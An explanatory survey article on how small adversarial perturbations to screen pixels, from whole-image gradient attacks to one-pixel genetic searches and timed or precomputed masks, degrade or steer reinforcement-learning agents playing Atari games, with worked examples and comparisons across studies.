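# Robustness of Pixel-Based Atari Agents to Small Changes in Their Input

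## What does an Atari agent see, and what counts as a small change?

An Atari agent is a computer program that learns to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, using little more than the picture on the screen and the score. Researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a reward when the score rises, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Since 2013 the adjustable part has usually been a neural network, a chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. Like image classifiers, these networks are vulnerable to small changes in their input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that an alteration of the picture too faint for a person to notice, or one confined to a few pixels, can make a well-trained agent play badly. A deliberate alteration of this kind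 is called a perturbation. How much harm it does depends on the game, the training algorithm, how one measures "small", and where the alteration enters between the console and the network.

### One frame of Pong

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that researchers usually use to study Atari agents. Built around an emulator of the console, it gives a program the current screen, accepts one of 18 joystick actions and returns the change in score. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, which in Pong hold such things as the positions of the ball and the two paddles. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes how the processor writes values into a video chip in step with each line of the television picture, and the chip turns them into pixels, so the console doesn't need to store a picture. The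 screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours, and is drawn 60 times a second.

The network receives a processed version of that screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) list the usual steps in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The agent acts only on every fourth screen or so and repeats its action on the ones it skips, which leaves about 15 decisions a second. It merges two successive screens into one, because some games draw an object only on every other screen, a flicker that the slow fade of old televisions hid. Most agents then convert colour to brightness and shrink the image to 84 × 84 pixels. Finally, the agent stacks this frame with the three before it, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

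For each decision in Pong, the agent receives a stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values, called the observation, which covers about a fifth of a second of play. Preprocessing differs between studies. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) shrank the screen to 110 × 84 and then cropped it to a square. In Space Invaders, they had to repeat actions for three screens instead of four, because at four the blinking lasers disappeared from the input. Preprocessing can remove a perturbation in the same way it can remove objects that matter to the game.

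The network passes the observation through two layers of small filters, which slide across the image and respond to local patterns, then through a layer of 256 units that combines the filters' outputs from across the image. The last layer has one output for each action. The agent's policy is the complete rule that maps observations to actions.

### From scores to an action

The meaning of the network's outputs depends on the algorithm. In a deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, each output is a Q-value, the network's estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. If the values in some Pong frame are 0.62 for up, 0.60 for staying put and 0.41 for down, the paddle goes up. The action gap, which is the difference between the two highest Q-values,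 is 0.02. A perturbation that raises all three values by 0.3 doesn't change the action, but one that raises the value of staying put by slightly more than 0.02 relative to up does, even if the network's estimates otherwise remain accurate.

Actor-critic methods train two things together, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how good the current situation is (the critic). A well-known example is A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Its network produces a raw score, or logit, z for each action and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

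p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 give probabilities of roughly 57%, 35% and 8%. The agent uses the critic's estimate in training but not to pick the action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates its network differently but also produces action probabilities. The agent draws its action from these at random, as *Execute Order 66* (2022), a study of tampering with training data, points out.

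Because the agent draws its action at random, it is less clear what counts as "a changed action". In the example, a perturbation that swaps the top two logits changes the most probable action, but the agent would have taken that new action about a third of the time without the perturbation. Huang and colleagues compute a perturbation by treating the highest-weighted action as the right one and trying to move the network away from it.

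### Three ways to measure a small change

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change the observation. For example, an attacker might alter a ten-pixel image, with brightness from 0 to 255, in two ways.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | Total change | Largest change to any pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 2 levels brighter | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| One pixel 20 levels brighter | 1 | 20 | 20 |

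The two changes are equal in total, but the second affects a tenth as many pixels and its largest change to any one pixel is ten times bigger. If δ_i is the change to pixel i, the three measures are the number of non-zero δ_i (the ℓ0 norm), the sum of |δ_i| (ℓ1) and the maximum of |δ_i| (ℓ∞). Some studies also use ℓ2, the square root of the summed squares, which falls between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

This matters when a study compares attacks "of the same size". Huang and colleagues set a single number ε for all their attacks, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.001, the attack that spreads over the picture may change each of the 28,224 values by up to 0.001. The attack with a limit on total change may concentrate the same total, about 28 units, on a few values, which is enough to turn 28 of them from full black to full white. In Pong, their few-pixel attack drew a fake second ball below the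 real one. The fake ball is easy to see, even though the attack had the same nominal size as an imperceptible one.

Pixel counts can also mislead, because they may refer to one frame or to the full stack of four. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes one altered pixel as about 0.01% of the input, which is one of the 7,056 pixels in a single frame. One altered value is about 0.004% of the full stack. An edit at the same position in all four frames alters four values, but a paper may call it one pixel.

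### Four places to make the change

An experimenter can intervene in the game's memory, on the screen image, in the preprocessed stack or in a single frame of that stack.

Editing the memory changes the state of the game, whereas the other three interventions leave the state unchanged and make only the picture wrong. If someone overwrites the byte that holds the ball's height, the ball moves, the console draws it correctly in its new position, and the best action may well be different. An agent that changes its action in response has not necessarily made a mistake. Machado and colleagues note that the memory and the joystick input together determine the emulator's next state, so the edit also affects later states.

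A change to the screen image affects the agent only if it survives preprocessing. Resizing reduces 33,600 screen pixels to 7,056, so each input pixel represents nearly five screen pixels. If the resizing averages them, changing one screen pixel changes the corresponding input pixel by about a fifth as much. Swapping one colour for another of equal brightness doesn't change the input. Very faint changes can't be shown on a screen. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels, so one level is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the ε = 0.001 perturbation rounds away to nothing. Huang and colleagues report that their altered inputs become identical to the originals when converted to 8 bits, yet without that conversion they often cut the agent's score by half or more. This shows that the network is sensitive to tiny numerical changes in its input, but not that someone who could alter only the screen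 image could achieve the same effect.

Huang and colleagues altered all four frames in the stack. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, object that this amounts to changing the agent's memory, because the agent has already stored three of those frames. Their own attack alters only the newest frame. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) bases a defence on the same restriction, using the stored frames to check the new one. An attacker who alters every incoming frame can still soon perturb the whole stack, because each altered frame stays there for the next three decisions. However, the attacker cannot go back and redesign the older perturbations to suit the current decision.

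Any change to the newest frame is also a change to the stack, but someone who can alter only the newest frame cannot make most changes to the stack, and even fewer could come from a real screen. An agent that fails against a stack perturbation may therefore withstand a screen perturbation of the same nominal size. However, if no stack perturbation within a budget can change the agent's action, then no screen alteration can either, as long as its effect after preprocessing fits the budget.

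### A changed action is not a lost point

Studies report two outcomes. One is whether the agent picks a different action on a given frame. The other is the score, which is the plain sum of rewards over a whole game.

In Pong, an agent can make dozens of wrong moves in a match with almost no effect on its score, because a paddle that drifts the wrong way while the ball is at the far end has time to come back. A match goes to 21 points, so results run from −21 to 21. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their 2013 agent with a 0.05 probability of a random action replacing the network's choice at each decision. The agent still averaged 20, while purely random play averaged −20.4.

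Different actions can have the same effect in a game. Bellemare and colleagues observe that few games distinguish all 18 actions at every step. In Beam Rider, for example, pulling the joystick down does nothing, and neither does pressing the button while a shot is in flight. A perturbation that switches the agent between two such actions is a success in studies that count changed actions, but it has no effect in studies that measure the score.

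Frames also differ in how easily a small change to them alters the agent's action. Qu and colleagues measured how evenly a Pong policy spread its probability over the actions. The spread was close to even when the ball was far from the paddle, so the action gap was tiny, whereas the policy concentrated on one action when the ball was near. At least in Pong, then, the actions that are easiest to change tend to be the ones that matter least, and they may account for most of the changes when an agent's actions change often.

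The agent still isn't safe, because an attacker can choose when to interfere. The 5% of random moves in the 2013 evaluation fell anywhere in the match, but a single wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point, and Huang and colleagues give examples of this. So neither measure can replace the other. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that an attack designed only to change actions may miss the most damaging perturbation, since it ignores how the game will unfold. The two measures also differ when the attacker wants to steer the agent. In Space Invaders, Hussenot and colleagues used a standard one-step attack to push a DQN agent into copying a stronger player. Up to about 75% of its actions matched, but its score never reached the stronger player's.

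Comparing scores from different papers requires care because a drop from 20 to 10 under one evaluation protocol is not equivalent to the same drop under another. Machado and colleagues found that researchers disagreed on whether an episode ends with a lost life or with the end of the game, how many screens to skip, and how to add randomness to an otherwise deterministic emulator.

### What the attacker knows

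With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each input value affects each output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses that calculation to produce a perturbation in one step. Black-box access gives the attacker less, but how much less varies. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the attackers could only submit observations and read the action probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attackers had no access to the target's weights, but they could train a similar network in the same game and compute a perturbation for it that might also work on the target. They knew the target's training algorithm in one version of the attack but not in a harder one. The term "black-box" therefore doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the real agent, and a result for one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

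Researchers also alter pixels and record the response to explain an agent's decisions. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of the observation by its supposed importance to a decision. Some methods compute the score by blurring or masking that part and measuring how much the agent's outputs change. Maier and colleagues point out that nobody independently knows what a deep network's decisions are actually based on, so a map can look convincing and be wrong.

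## How much do faint changes across the whole screen damage or steer play?

Most attacks that faintly change the whole picture build on FGSM, a one-step method. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues developed it for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues then applied it to game-playing networks. The method works because the input has 28,224 values, and changes too small to matter in any one pixel can have a large effect when all the values move in the worst direction at once.

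### From a weighted sum to FGSM

Suppose the score for an action were a plain weighted sum of the input values, g(x) = Σ w_i x_i. A perturbation η then changes the score by Σ w_i η_i. If no value may move by more than ε, each term is largest when η_i equals +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

η = ε sign(w)

and it raises the score by ε Σ|w_i|. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the total for a full Atari observation is about 0.28, or fourteen times the action gap of 0.02 in the earlier Pong example. Random signs would mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical effect of random signs is smaller by a factor of √28,224 = 168, which leaves less than 0.002.

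A real network isn't linear, but for small enough changes it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in the place of w. The attacker also needs a quantity to push up. For policies this is a loss J, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its own preferred action, since a game frame comes with no correct label. The perturbation becomes

η = ε sign(∇_x J)

and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Huang and colleagues explain the success of such a crude approximation by noting that trained networks are often linear over surprisingly large regions of their input.

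FGSM needs an extra step to work on a DQN. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action probability 1 and the others 0. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters which Q-value is highest, so J and its gradient both stay at zero, and FGSM can't use a zero gradient to choose how to change the pixels. Huang and colleagues solve this by applying the softmax function to the Q-values, but only when computing the perturbation. Q-values of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.41 become probabilities of roughly 36%, 35% and 29%. These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient can be used to find pixel changes that make the first action less likely relative to the other two.

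The same linear argument gives a different perturbation for each kind of budget. Here d is the number of input values.

| What the budget limits | Best perturbation | Limit at ε = 0.001, d = 28,224 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | ε sign(∇J) | 0.001 |
| Root of the summed squares (ℓ2) | ε√d × ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂ | 0.168 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | Push the values with the largest gradients as far as they go until the total reaches εd | 28.2 |

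Each of these three budgets allows every perturbation that the one before it allows, so an attacker with the third, the ℓ1 budget, has all the options of the other two and many more. Huang and colleagues found that the ℓ1 attack did the most damage at a given ε. Their way of matching the budgets favours that result but doesn't guarantee it, because large changes to a few pixels can fall outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

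### Four games, three algorithms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest (a submarine game) and Chopper Command (a helicopter shooter). They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can shift the action probabilities. For each game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged every result over ten plays of the game.

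The attacks lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. The ℓ∞ attack often halved the score even at ε = 0.001, a change too small to survive rounding to 8-bit colour. DQN agents were the most fragile, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. That ranking is based on few networks, and only one A3C network for Seaquest performed well enough to be included.

The fake ball in Pong came from the ℓ1 attack on a DQN agent. The agent had chosen a good move on the clean frame. On the altered one it chose a different move, missed the real ball and lost the point. A person might also hesitate at a screen with two balls, so this case looks more like a forged game object than like a network reacting to meaningless noise. (Finding a single damaging pixel doesn't even require a gradient, since a genetic search can do it.)

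In Huang and colleagues' black-box tests, perturbations did less damage when they were computed on a similar network instead of the target itself, and even less when the two networks were trained with different algorithms. Even then, the score fell considerably in most games, particularly at larger ε. The ℓ1 attack was the exception, because it lost almost none of its effect when transferred between most combinations of algorithms. The fake ball suggests a reason, which Huang and colleagues did not test, that two networks that play Pong well may have quite different weights but both have to respond to something that looks like a ball.

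### Noise, timing and retraining in Pong

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) studied one A3C agent in Pong, independently of Huang and colleagues and at the same time. The agent's input was smaller, a single 42 × 42 frame, or 1,764 values. Kos and Song first compared FGSM with random noise, adding to each pixel a random amount between 0 and β. The agent played about as well as before up to β = 0.02, but very poorly from β = 0.05. FGSM damaged its play at ε = 0.001, a fiftieth of the latter noise level. The linear calculation gives a similar ratio, √1,764 = 42, but the match is loose because they tried only a few levels and their noise only brightened pixels.

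They then attacked less often, with ε fixed at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. So a perturbation computed for one frame of Pong still works on the next nine, and the first variant was weak because it left those frames clean.

Kos and Song also used the agent's critic to choose which frames to perturb. The critic's estimate rises when a reward is near, so they perturbed a frame only when the estimate for the clean image exceeded 1.4. This took about 120 perturbations per game and did far more harm than perturbing every tenth frame, which took 125. This attack requires access to the critic as well as the policy.

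Kos and Song also retrained the agent while perturbing its input, using random noise in some runs and FGSM in others. With enough perturbation during retraining, the agent recovered its performance under FGSM, even at strengths well above those used in retraining. They warn that slower attacks, which search for a perturbation over many steps, may still succeed.

Kos and Song's pictures of the policy support the warning. They took one frame, moved away from it along the FGSM direction and a random perpendicular direction, and coloured each point of that plane by the action the agent most often chose there. The result was a patchwork, even after they merged Pong's six joystick actions into the three that differ in effect. Retraining didn't smooth it and seemed to break it up further. However, the pictures cover only one frame, and Kos and Song sampled a stochastic policy only seven times per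 point. Where two actions are almost equally likely, so few samples would produce speckle even if the policy were smooth.

### Steering the agent

An attacker may want more than failure. To make the agent take a particular action, the attacker computes the loss for that action and moves the pixels so as to lower it. One step is often too coarse for this, so many attacks repeat it. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) gives the repeated form of FGSM, also known as projected gradient descent:

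x_(N+1) = clip_ε(x_N + α sign(∇_x J(x_N)))

Here α is the size of each step, and clipping keeps the altered image within the budget around the original. To steer the agent toward a chosen action, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

An attacker who can control single actions must still decide which actions to impose. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) solves this with planning. Its "enchanting attack" aims for a target state, such as a particular position in Ms Pacman. A separate network predicts future frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, samples again around those, and settles on a plan after a few rounds. It perturbs the current frame to make the agent take the plan's first action, then observes the result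 and plans again. The attack led DQN and A3C agents to the chosen state more than 70% of the time.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a different reward. In Pong, their attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent returned it. They placed a second network in front of a trained DQN, where it could only add a perturbation to the picture. They then froze the DQN and trained the pair by ordinary reinforcement learning on the new reward. Without the attack, the eight victim agents hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack they hit it far more often, matching agents trained from scratch for that goal.

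The stated budget for this attack, ε = 0.0001, is a tenth of Huang and colleagues' figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the papers convert ε to an ℓ2 limit differently. Tretschk and colleagues multiply ε by 28,224, which gives a limit of 2.8, whereas Huang and colleagues multiply by √28,224. On Huang and colleagues' scale, the budget would be about 0.017, a change of roughly four steps of 8-bit colour in a typical pixel value. Tretschk and colleagues describe the perturbation as visible, though not enough to disturb a human player.

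Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, using an agent trained for the new goal to choose each action and FGSM to make the victim take it. Against the five agents they had trained themselves, this attack imposed the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time and worked about as well as the trained attacker. Against three ready-made agents from OpenAI, it succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time and did much worse than the trained attacker, which could still steer them. The OpenAI agents had trained on 200 million frames instead of 80 million, with a different schedule of random exploration, and Tretschk and colleagues suspect that this made them harder to manipulate.

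Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin made a DQN agent copy Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines several improvements to DQN, in Space Invaders (*Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*). They altered only the newest frame at each decision. With an iterative attack of about 1.5 grey levels out of 255, the DQN came close to Rainbow's average score, and the best results came when more than 95% of its actions matched Rainbow's. A one-step attack wasn't precise enough. When they repeated the experiment on an untrained network, it played as well as a DQN trained for 200 million steps, with changes of about 2.7 grey levels. All the skill in that case came from Rainbow, so successful steering is not evidence that an agent has learned the behaviour it shows under attack.

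### Masks computed in advance

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each frame. Kos and Song's results with reused perturbations had already suggested that this may not be necessary, and several later attacks compute their perturbations before the game begins.

Hussenot and colleagues built CopyCAT, an attack that alters only the newest frame, using one mask per action. The attacker records 10,000 frames of the agent's play, then optimises a single mask δ_a for each action a to make the agent as likely as possible to choose a, on average over those frames. The optimisation caps the largest change and penalises the mask's overall size. During the game, a policy of the attacker's choice selects an action, and the attacker adds the matching mask. The masks also work on frames outside the recording, which matters because an agent under outside control soon reaches situations it would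 not have reached alone. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that each mask shifts the whole range of game images into a region where the network prefers one action.

An attacker who just wants the agent to lose needs only one mask. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built such masks for DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C) in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They recorded one game and kept the frames in which the choice of action mattered most. Whenever the current mask failed to change the action in one of these frames, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then trimmed the mask to the budget. They repeated this until the mask changed the action in 95% of the frames or they reached a set number of passes.

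At ε = 0.01, the best mask took a DQN agent in Pong from 21, a perfect score, to −21. Even at 0.004, about one step of 8-bit colour, it cut the score by more than half for every algorithm in every game. Only the PPO agent in Freeway kept some of its score at 0.01. Random noise up to 0.01 had little effect. A variant that puts the same mask on every frame in the stack was somewhat weaker but still lowered the Pong agent's score to −19.8.

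These experiments also showed that FGSM is fast enough for a live game, contrary to a common objection. Computing FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds for the DQN agent in Pong, while the console draws a new screen about every 17 milliseconds. Adding a ready-made mask took 0.027 milliseconds. However, FGSM in its usual form changes frames that the agent has already stored, whereas a mask can be added to each frame as it arrives.

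The evidence on constant masks is somewhat inconsistent. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* found that a single mask under an ℓ2 budget reduced Rainbow to random play at about one grey level and DQN at about two, but that masks under an ℓ∞ budget were ineffective. Tekgul and colleagues' masks also had an ℓ∞ budget, yet they worked at about 2.5 grey levels, and one version was computed much as in the first study, by averaging gradients over a game. The two studies have no game in common, so the difference could come from Space Invaders, the agents or the details of the computation. In the first study, Rainbow was also more sensitive to constant masks than DQN, even though it played better.

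### Recent attacks

As of 2026, faint perturbations still ruin Atari play, at least for agents of the standard design. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in the four games that Huang and colleagues had used, plus Breakout and Q*bert. The agents used the small network from 2013, so the results are weak evidence about larger and newer designs.

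The AAT attack by He and colleagues uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to produce each perturbation from the recent history of frames, actions and earlier perturbations. They trained it on 40,000 recorded games in which older attacks or random noise had disturbed an agent, and weighted the training towards the perturbations that had most reduced the agent's future reward. The ℓ2 budget is 1.5, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.009 in the notation of Huang and colleagues if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the earlier study.

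He and colleagues ran each attack twice, once with full access to the target and once through a substitute network with a different structure. The table gives the range of scores across the four algorithms, each averaged over ten games.

| | Pong | Breakout | Chopper Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.8 to 21.0 | 356 to 427 | 3,556 to 3,864 |
| FGSM, full access | −20.5 to −19.6 | 34 to 41 | 401 to 470 |
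| FGSM, through a substitute | 18.4 to 20.3 | 118 to 130 | 2,015 to 2,307 |
| AAT, full access | −21.0 to −19.9 | 6 to 8 | 409 to 421 |
| AAT, through a substitute | −19.0 to −16.1 | 20 to 28 | 569 to 636 |

When the attacker has full access to the agent, plain FGSM still does about as much damage as the new attack in Pong and Chopper Command. DQN also no longer stands out as the weakest algorithm, but at this budget every agent in Pong loses almost every point, so the scores there are too close to rank the algorithms.

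The results of attacks computed on a substitute network are more informative. Transferred FGSM barely affected Pong, but it removed about two fifths of the score in Chopper Command and about two thirds in Breakout. Huang and colleagues had found that perturbations transferred even between algorithms, but all their networks had the same structure, and He and colleagues' substitutes did not. The earlier result may therefore overstate how well FGSM works for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. AAT largely closes the gap without querying the target, although the attacker still needs a copy of the game to train the substitutes. He and colleagues also report transfer results for Space Invaders, Q*bert and Seaquest. Most of those averages match the full-access ones to the second decimal, which is very unlikely for separate runs, so they cannot support a conclusion about transfer.

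*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the vulnerability as "broad and persistent" and points to perturbation directions that don't depend on the particular policy and affect even agents trained to resist attack. The diffusion-guided perturbations in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also work on a PPO agent in Pong.

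The evidence on newer kinds of policy comes from robotics. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested precomputed masks on simulated robot arms that had learned by imitating demonstrations. A diffusion policy builds each movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. In a task named Can, this policy succeeded 99% of the time under random noise but never under a mask designed for it. The same mask cut the success rate of a plain imitation network from 72% to 1%, and that of a more recent transformer-based policy from 93% to 50%. In an easier task, Lift, the diffusion policy still succeeded 97% of the time under a mask made for it, because that task leaves more room for inaccurate movements.

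## How few pixels, and how few frames, are enough?

A whole-screen attack may alter all 28,224 values of the observation, and most such attacks do so at every decision. Qu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed by changing only a few pixels on a small share of frames, without seeing the network's weights. Their most extreme result was in Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Altering one pixel on about six of 535 frames cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7.

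### When has the action changed?

Suppose the policy's most probable action on the clean observation s is o. For a perturbation δ, the attacker maximises

F(δ) = max_(e ≠ o) π(e | s + δ) − π(o | s + δ)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a. The first term is the probability of the best rival action on the altered observation, and the second is the probability of the original action. On the clean observation F can't be positive, because o is the most probable action there, and F equals minus the action gap. If F rises above zero, at least one other action has become more probable than o. A policy that always takes its most probable action will then do something else.

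With the logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 from the earlier example, F starts at about −0.23. If an edit changes the first two logits to 1.6 and 1.9, the probabilities become 39.2%, 52.9% and 7.9%, and F rises to 0.14. The edit counts as a success, although an agent that samples its actions from these probabilities would still take the original action 39% of the time.

F treats all rival actions alike, including any that have the same effect in the game as the original action, and the search does not favor the one that would lose the most points. The whole-game scores are therefore better evidence of damage.

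### Searching by trial and error

FGSM uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a change, which works when each value moves very little, but a few-pixel edit may turn a pixel from black to white. Suppose one unit in the network outputs max(0, 3x − 1), where x is a pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the pixel is black, the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack would leave the pixel unchanged, even though turning it white would raise the unit's output from 0 to 2.

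*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of image classifiers, makes this precise. Let m be the margin by which the original answer leads, Φ the drop in m that the gradient predicts for the best change to one pixel, C the number of values stored for that pixel, and λ a bound on how fast the gradient changes as the pixel does. Since no value can move by more than 1, the change in m is at most

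−Φ + λC/2

The gradient therefore guarantees progress only if Φ is larger than λC/2. If no pixel meets that condition, an attack that accepts every step the gradient suggests may make no progress. An attack can avoid this by trying each change and keeping it only if the margin falls. In one worked case with an image of 1,024 pixels, a blind attack that accepts every step would in theory succeed at most once in about 70 million steps, whereas a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

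Qu and colleagues use a genetic search, which also works by trying changes and keeping the better ones. It needs no gradient, only the policy's probabilities. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, reused the attack as a test problem for search algorithms and describe the encoding. Each pixel takes three numbers, for its horizontal position, its vertical position and the change in brightness, so a four-pixel edit is a list of twelve. The search then runs as follows:

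1. Create ten random lists.
2. Apply each one to the observation, query the policy and compute F.
3. Favour the lists with the highest F as parents, and make new lists by cutting two parents at the same point and joining the first part of one to the second part of the other.
4. Change some of the numbers at random, then return to step 2.

In Hou and colleagues' version, each random mutation has a standard deviation of half the full range. For a position, this is about 42 pixels, so a mutation usually moves the edit to a different part of the screen instead of shifting it slightly.

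A failed search by Qu and colleagues is weak evidence that a frame is safe, because each search tries only a small fraction of the possible edits. They allowed at most 400 queries per search, or about 40 generations of ten. A frame has 7,056 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, so there are about 1.8 million possible one-pixel edits, and a search tries at most about one in 4,500 of them. For four pixels, the number of possible edits is about 4 × 10²³.

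A successful search suggests that working edits aren't extremely rare. For 400 random guesses to have a 50% chance of success, about 0.17% of all one-pixel edits, or roughly 3,000, would have to work. A genetic search can succeed with fewer working edits because F rewards partial progress, but this requires the attacker to see the probabilities. An attacker who saw only the chosen action would get no signal until the action changed.

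### One to four pixels

Qu and colleagues tested agents trained with four algorithms on six games, including Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Q*bert, with 30 runs for each setting. They varied the number of pixels in one set of experiments and the number of attacked frames in another.

Changing a single pixel cut the Breakout score by more than half for all four algorithms. Changing two pixels cut the DQN agent's Q*bert score from about 10,000 points to zero. Across the games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool most of the policies almost completely.

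Qu and colleagues chose to highlight Breakout, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. "More than half" has no clear meaning in Pong, where an agent whose score falls from 20 to 0 has gone from winning almost every point to winning half of them. In Space Invaders, even a thoroughly misled agent tends to score some points, because stray shots still hit something. The whole-picture attacks in *PGN* (2023) lowered a Pong agent's score from 21 to −21, but the most damaging of them left a Space Invaders agent with 179 of its 719 points. So a few-pixel attack that leaves a quarter of the score in Space Invaders may have fooled the agent about as completely as one that leaves 6% in Breakout.

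Thirty runs average out the randomness in the game and the search, but they don't measure how much the result would vary between networks trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights.

In the experiments that varied the number of pixels, the attacker also left most frames untouched, which makes the damage more striking. These experiments measure the score when the attacker edits frames on which the policy is confident, with a separate search for each one, so they don't show how often one pixel can change the action on an ordinary frame.

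### Which frames are worth attacking?

Qu and colleagues choose frames by the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

With three actions, the policy's entropy H ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all are equally likely. The attacker perturbs only frames where H is below a threshold, which in Pong are mostly those where the ball is near the paddle. A confident policy is usually harder to change, but a wrong action on one of these frames is more likely to lose a point. Computing H takes one query on the clean frame and, unlike Kos and Song's value-guided timing, doesn't require access to a critic.

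Lin and colleagues had already treated timing as a problem of its own in 2017. An attacker facing a game of L decisions can choose among 2^L sets of moments to strike, and each strike changes the frames that come later, so finding the best set is impractical. They replaced the problem with a simple rule, called the strategically timed attack:

strike if max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s) ≥ β

The left side measures how strongly the agent prefers its most preferred action to its least preferred one, and β controls how often the attacker strikes. The attacker then perturbs the image to make the agent take its least preferred action, rather than just any different action. The perturbation covers the whole image and changes each value by less than 0.007 on a 0-to-1 scale. In their Pong example, an attack when the ball was close made the agent move down instead of up and lose the point.

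"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C agents in Ms Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of an agent's decisions did as much damage as attacking all of them. DQN was more fragile than A3C in most of the games, though not in Pong.

The two timing rules can disagree with each other, and neither measures how easily an action flips.

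| Action probabilities | Action gap | Lin and colleagues' preference | Entropy (maximum 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 64%, 18%, 18% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 97%, 2%, 1% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

Measured by entropy, the policy in the first row is more confident than the one in the second, but its two best actions are tied, so the slightest change to the input decides between them. If those two actions have the same effect in the game, the change does no harm. If the entropy threshold is loose, the attacker may select some frames like this.

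Both rules are also awkward to apply to DQN, which has no action probabilities. Like Huang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues apply the softmax function to the Q-values, but they first divide the Q-values by a number T, the temperature. They used T = 1, which gives a preference of only 0.07 for Q-values of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.41. T = 0.05 would give 0.58. The same threshold can therefore select very different numbers of frames from two agents, even if both would play the same moves.

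The 1% of frames that sufficed for Qu and colleagues in Breakout isn't directly comparable with the 25% that Lin and colleagues needed, because Lin and colleagues didn't test Breakout and their figure is an average over five games and two algorithms. The two studies therefore don't show that timing by entropy is 25 times as efficient. Breakout may also be unusually easy to attack, since a full game gives the player only five balls, and six well-timed edits come to about one per ball. In Seaquest or Ms Pacman, the agent collects points in many small steps, and one wrong move seldom ends the game.

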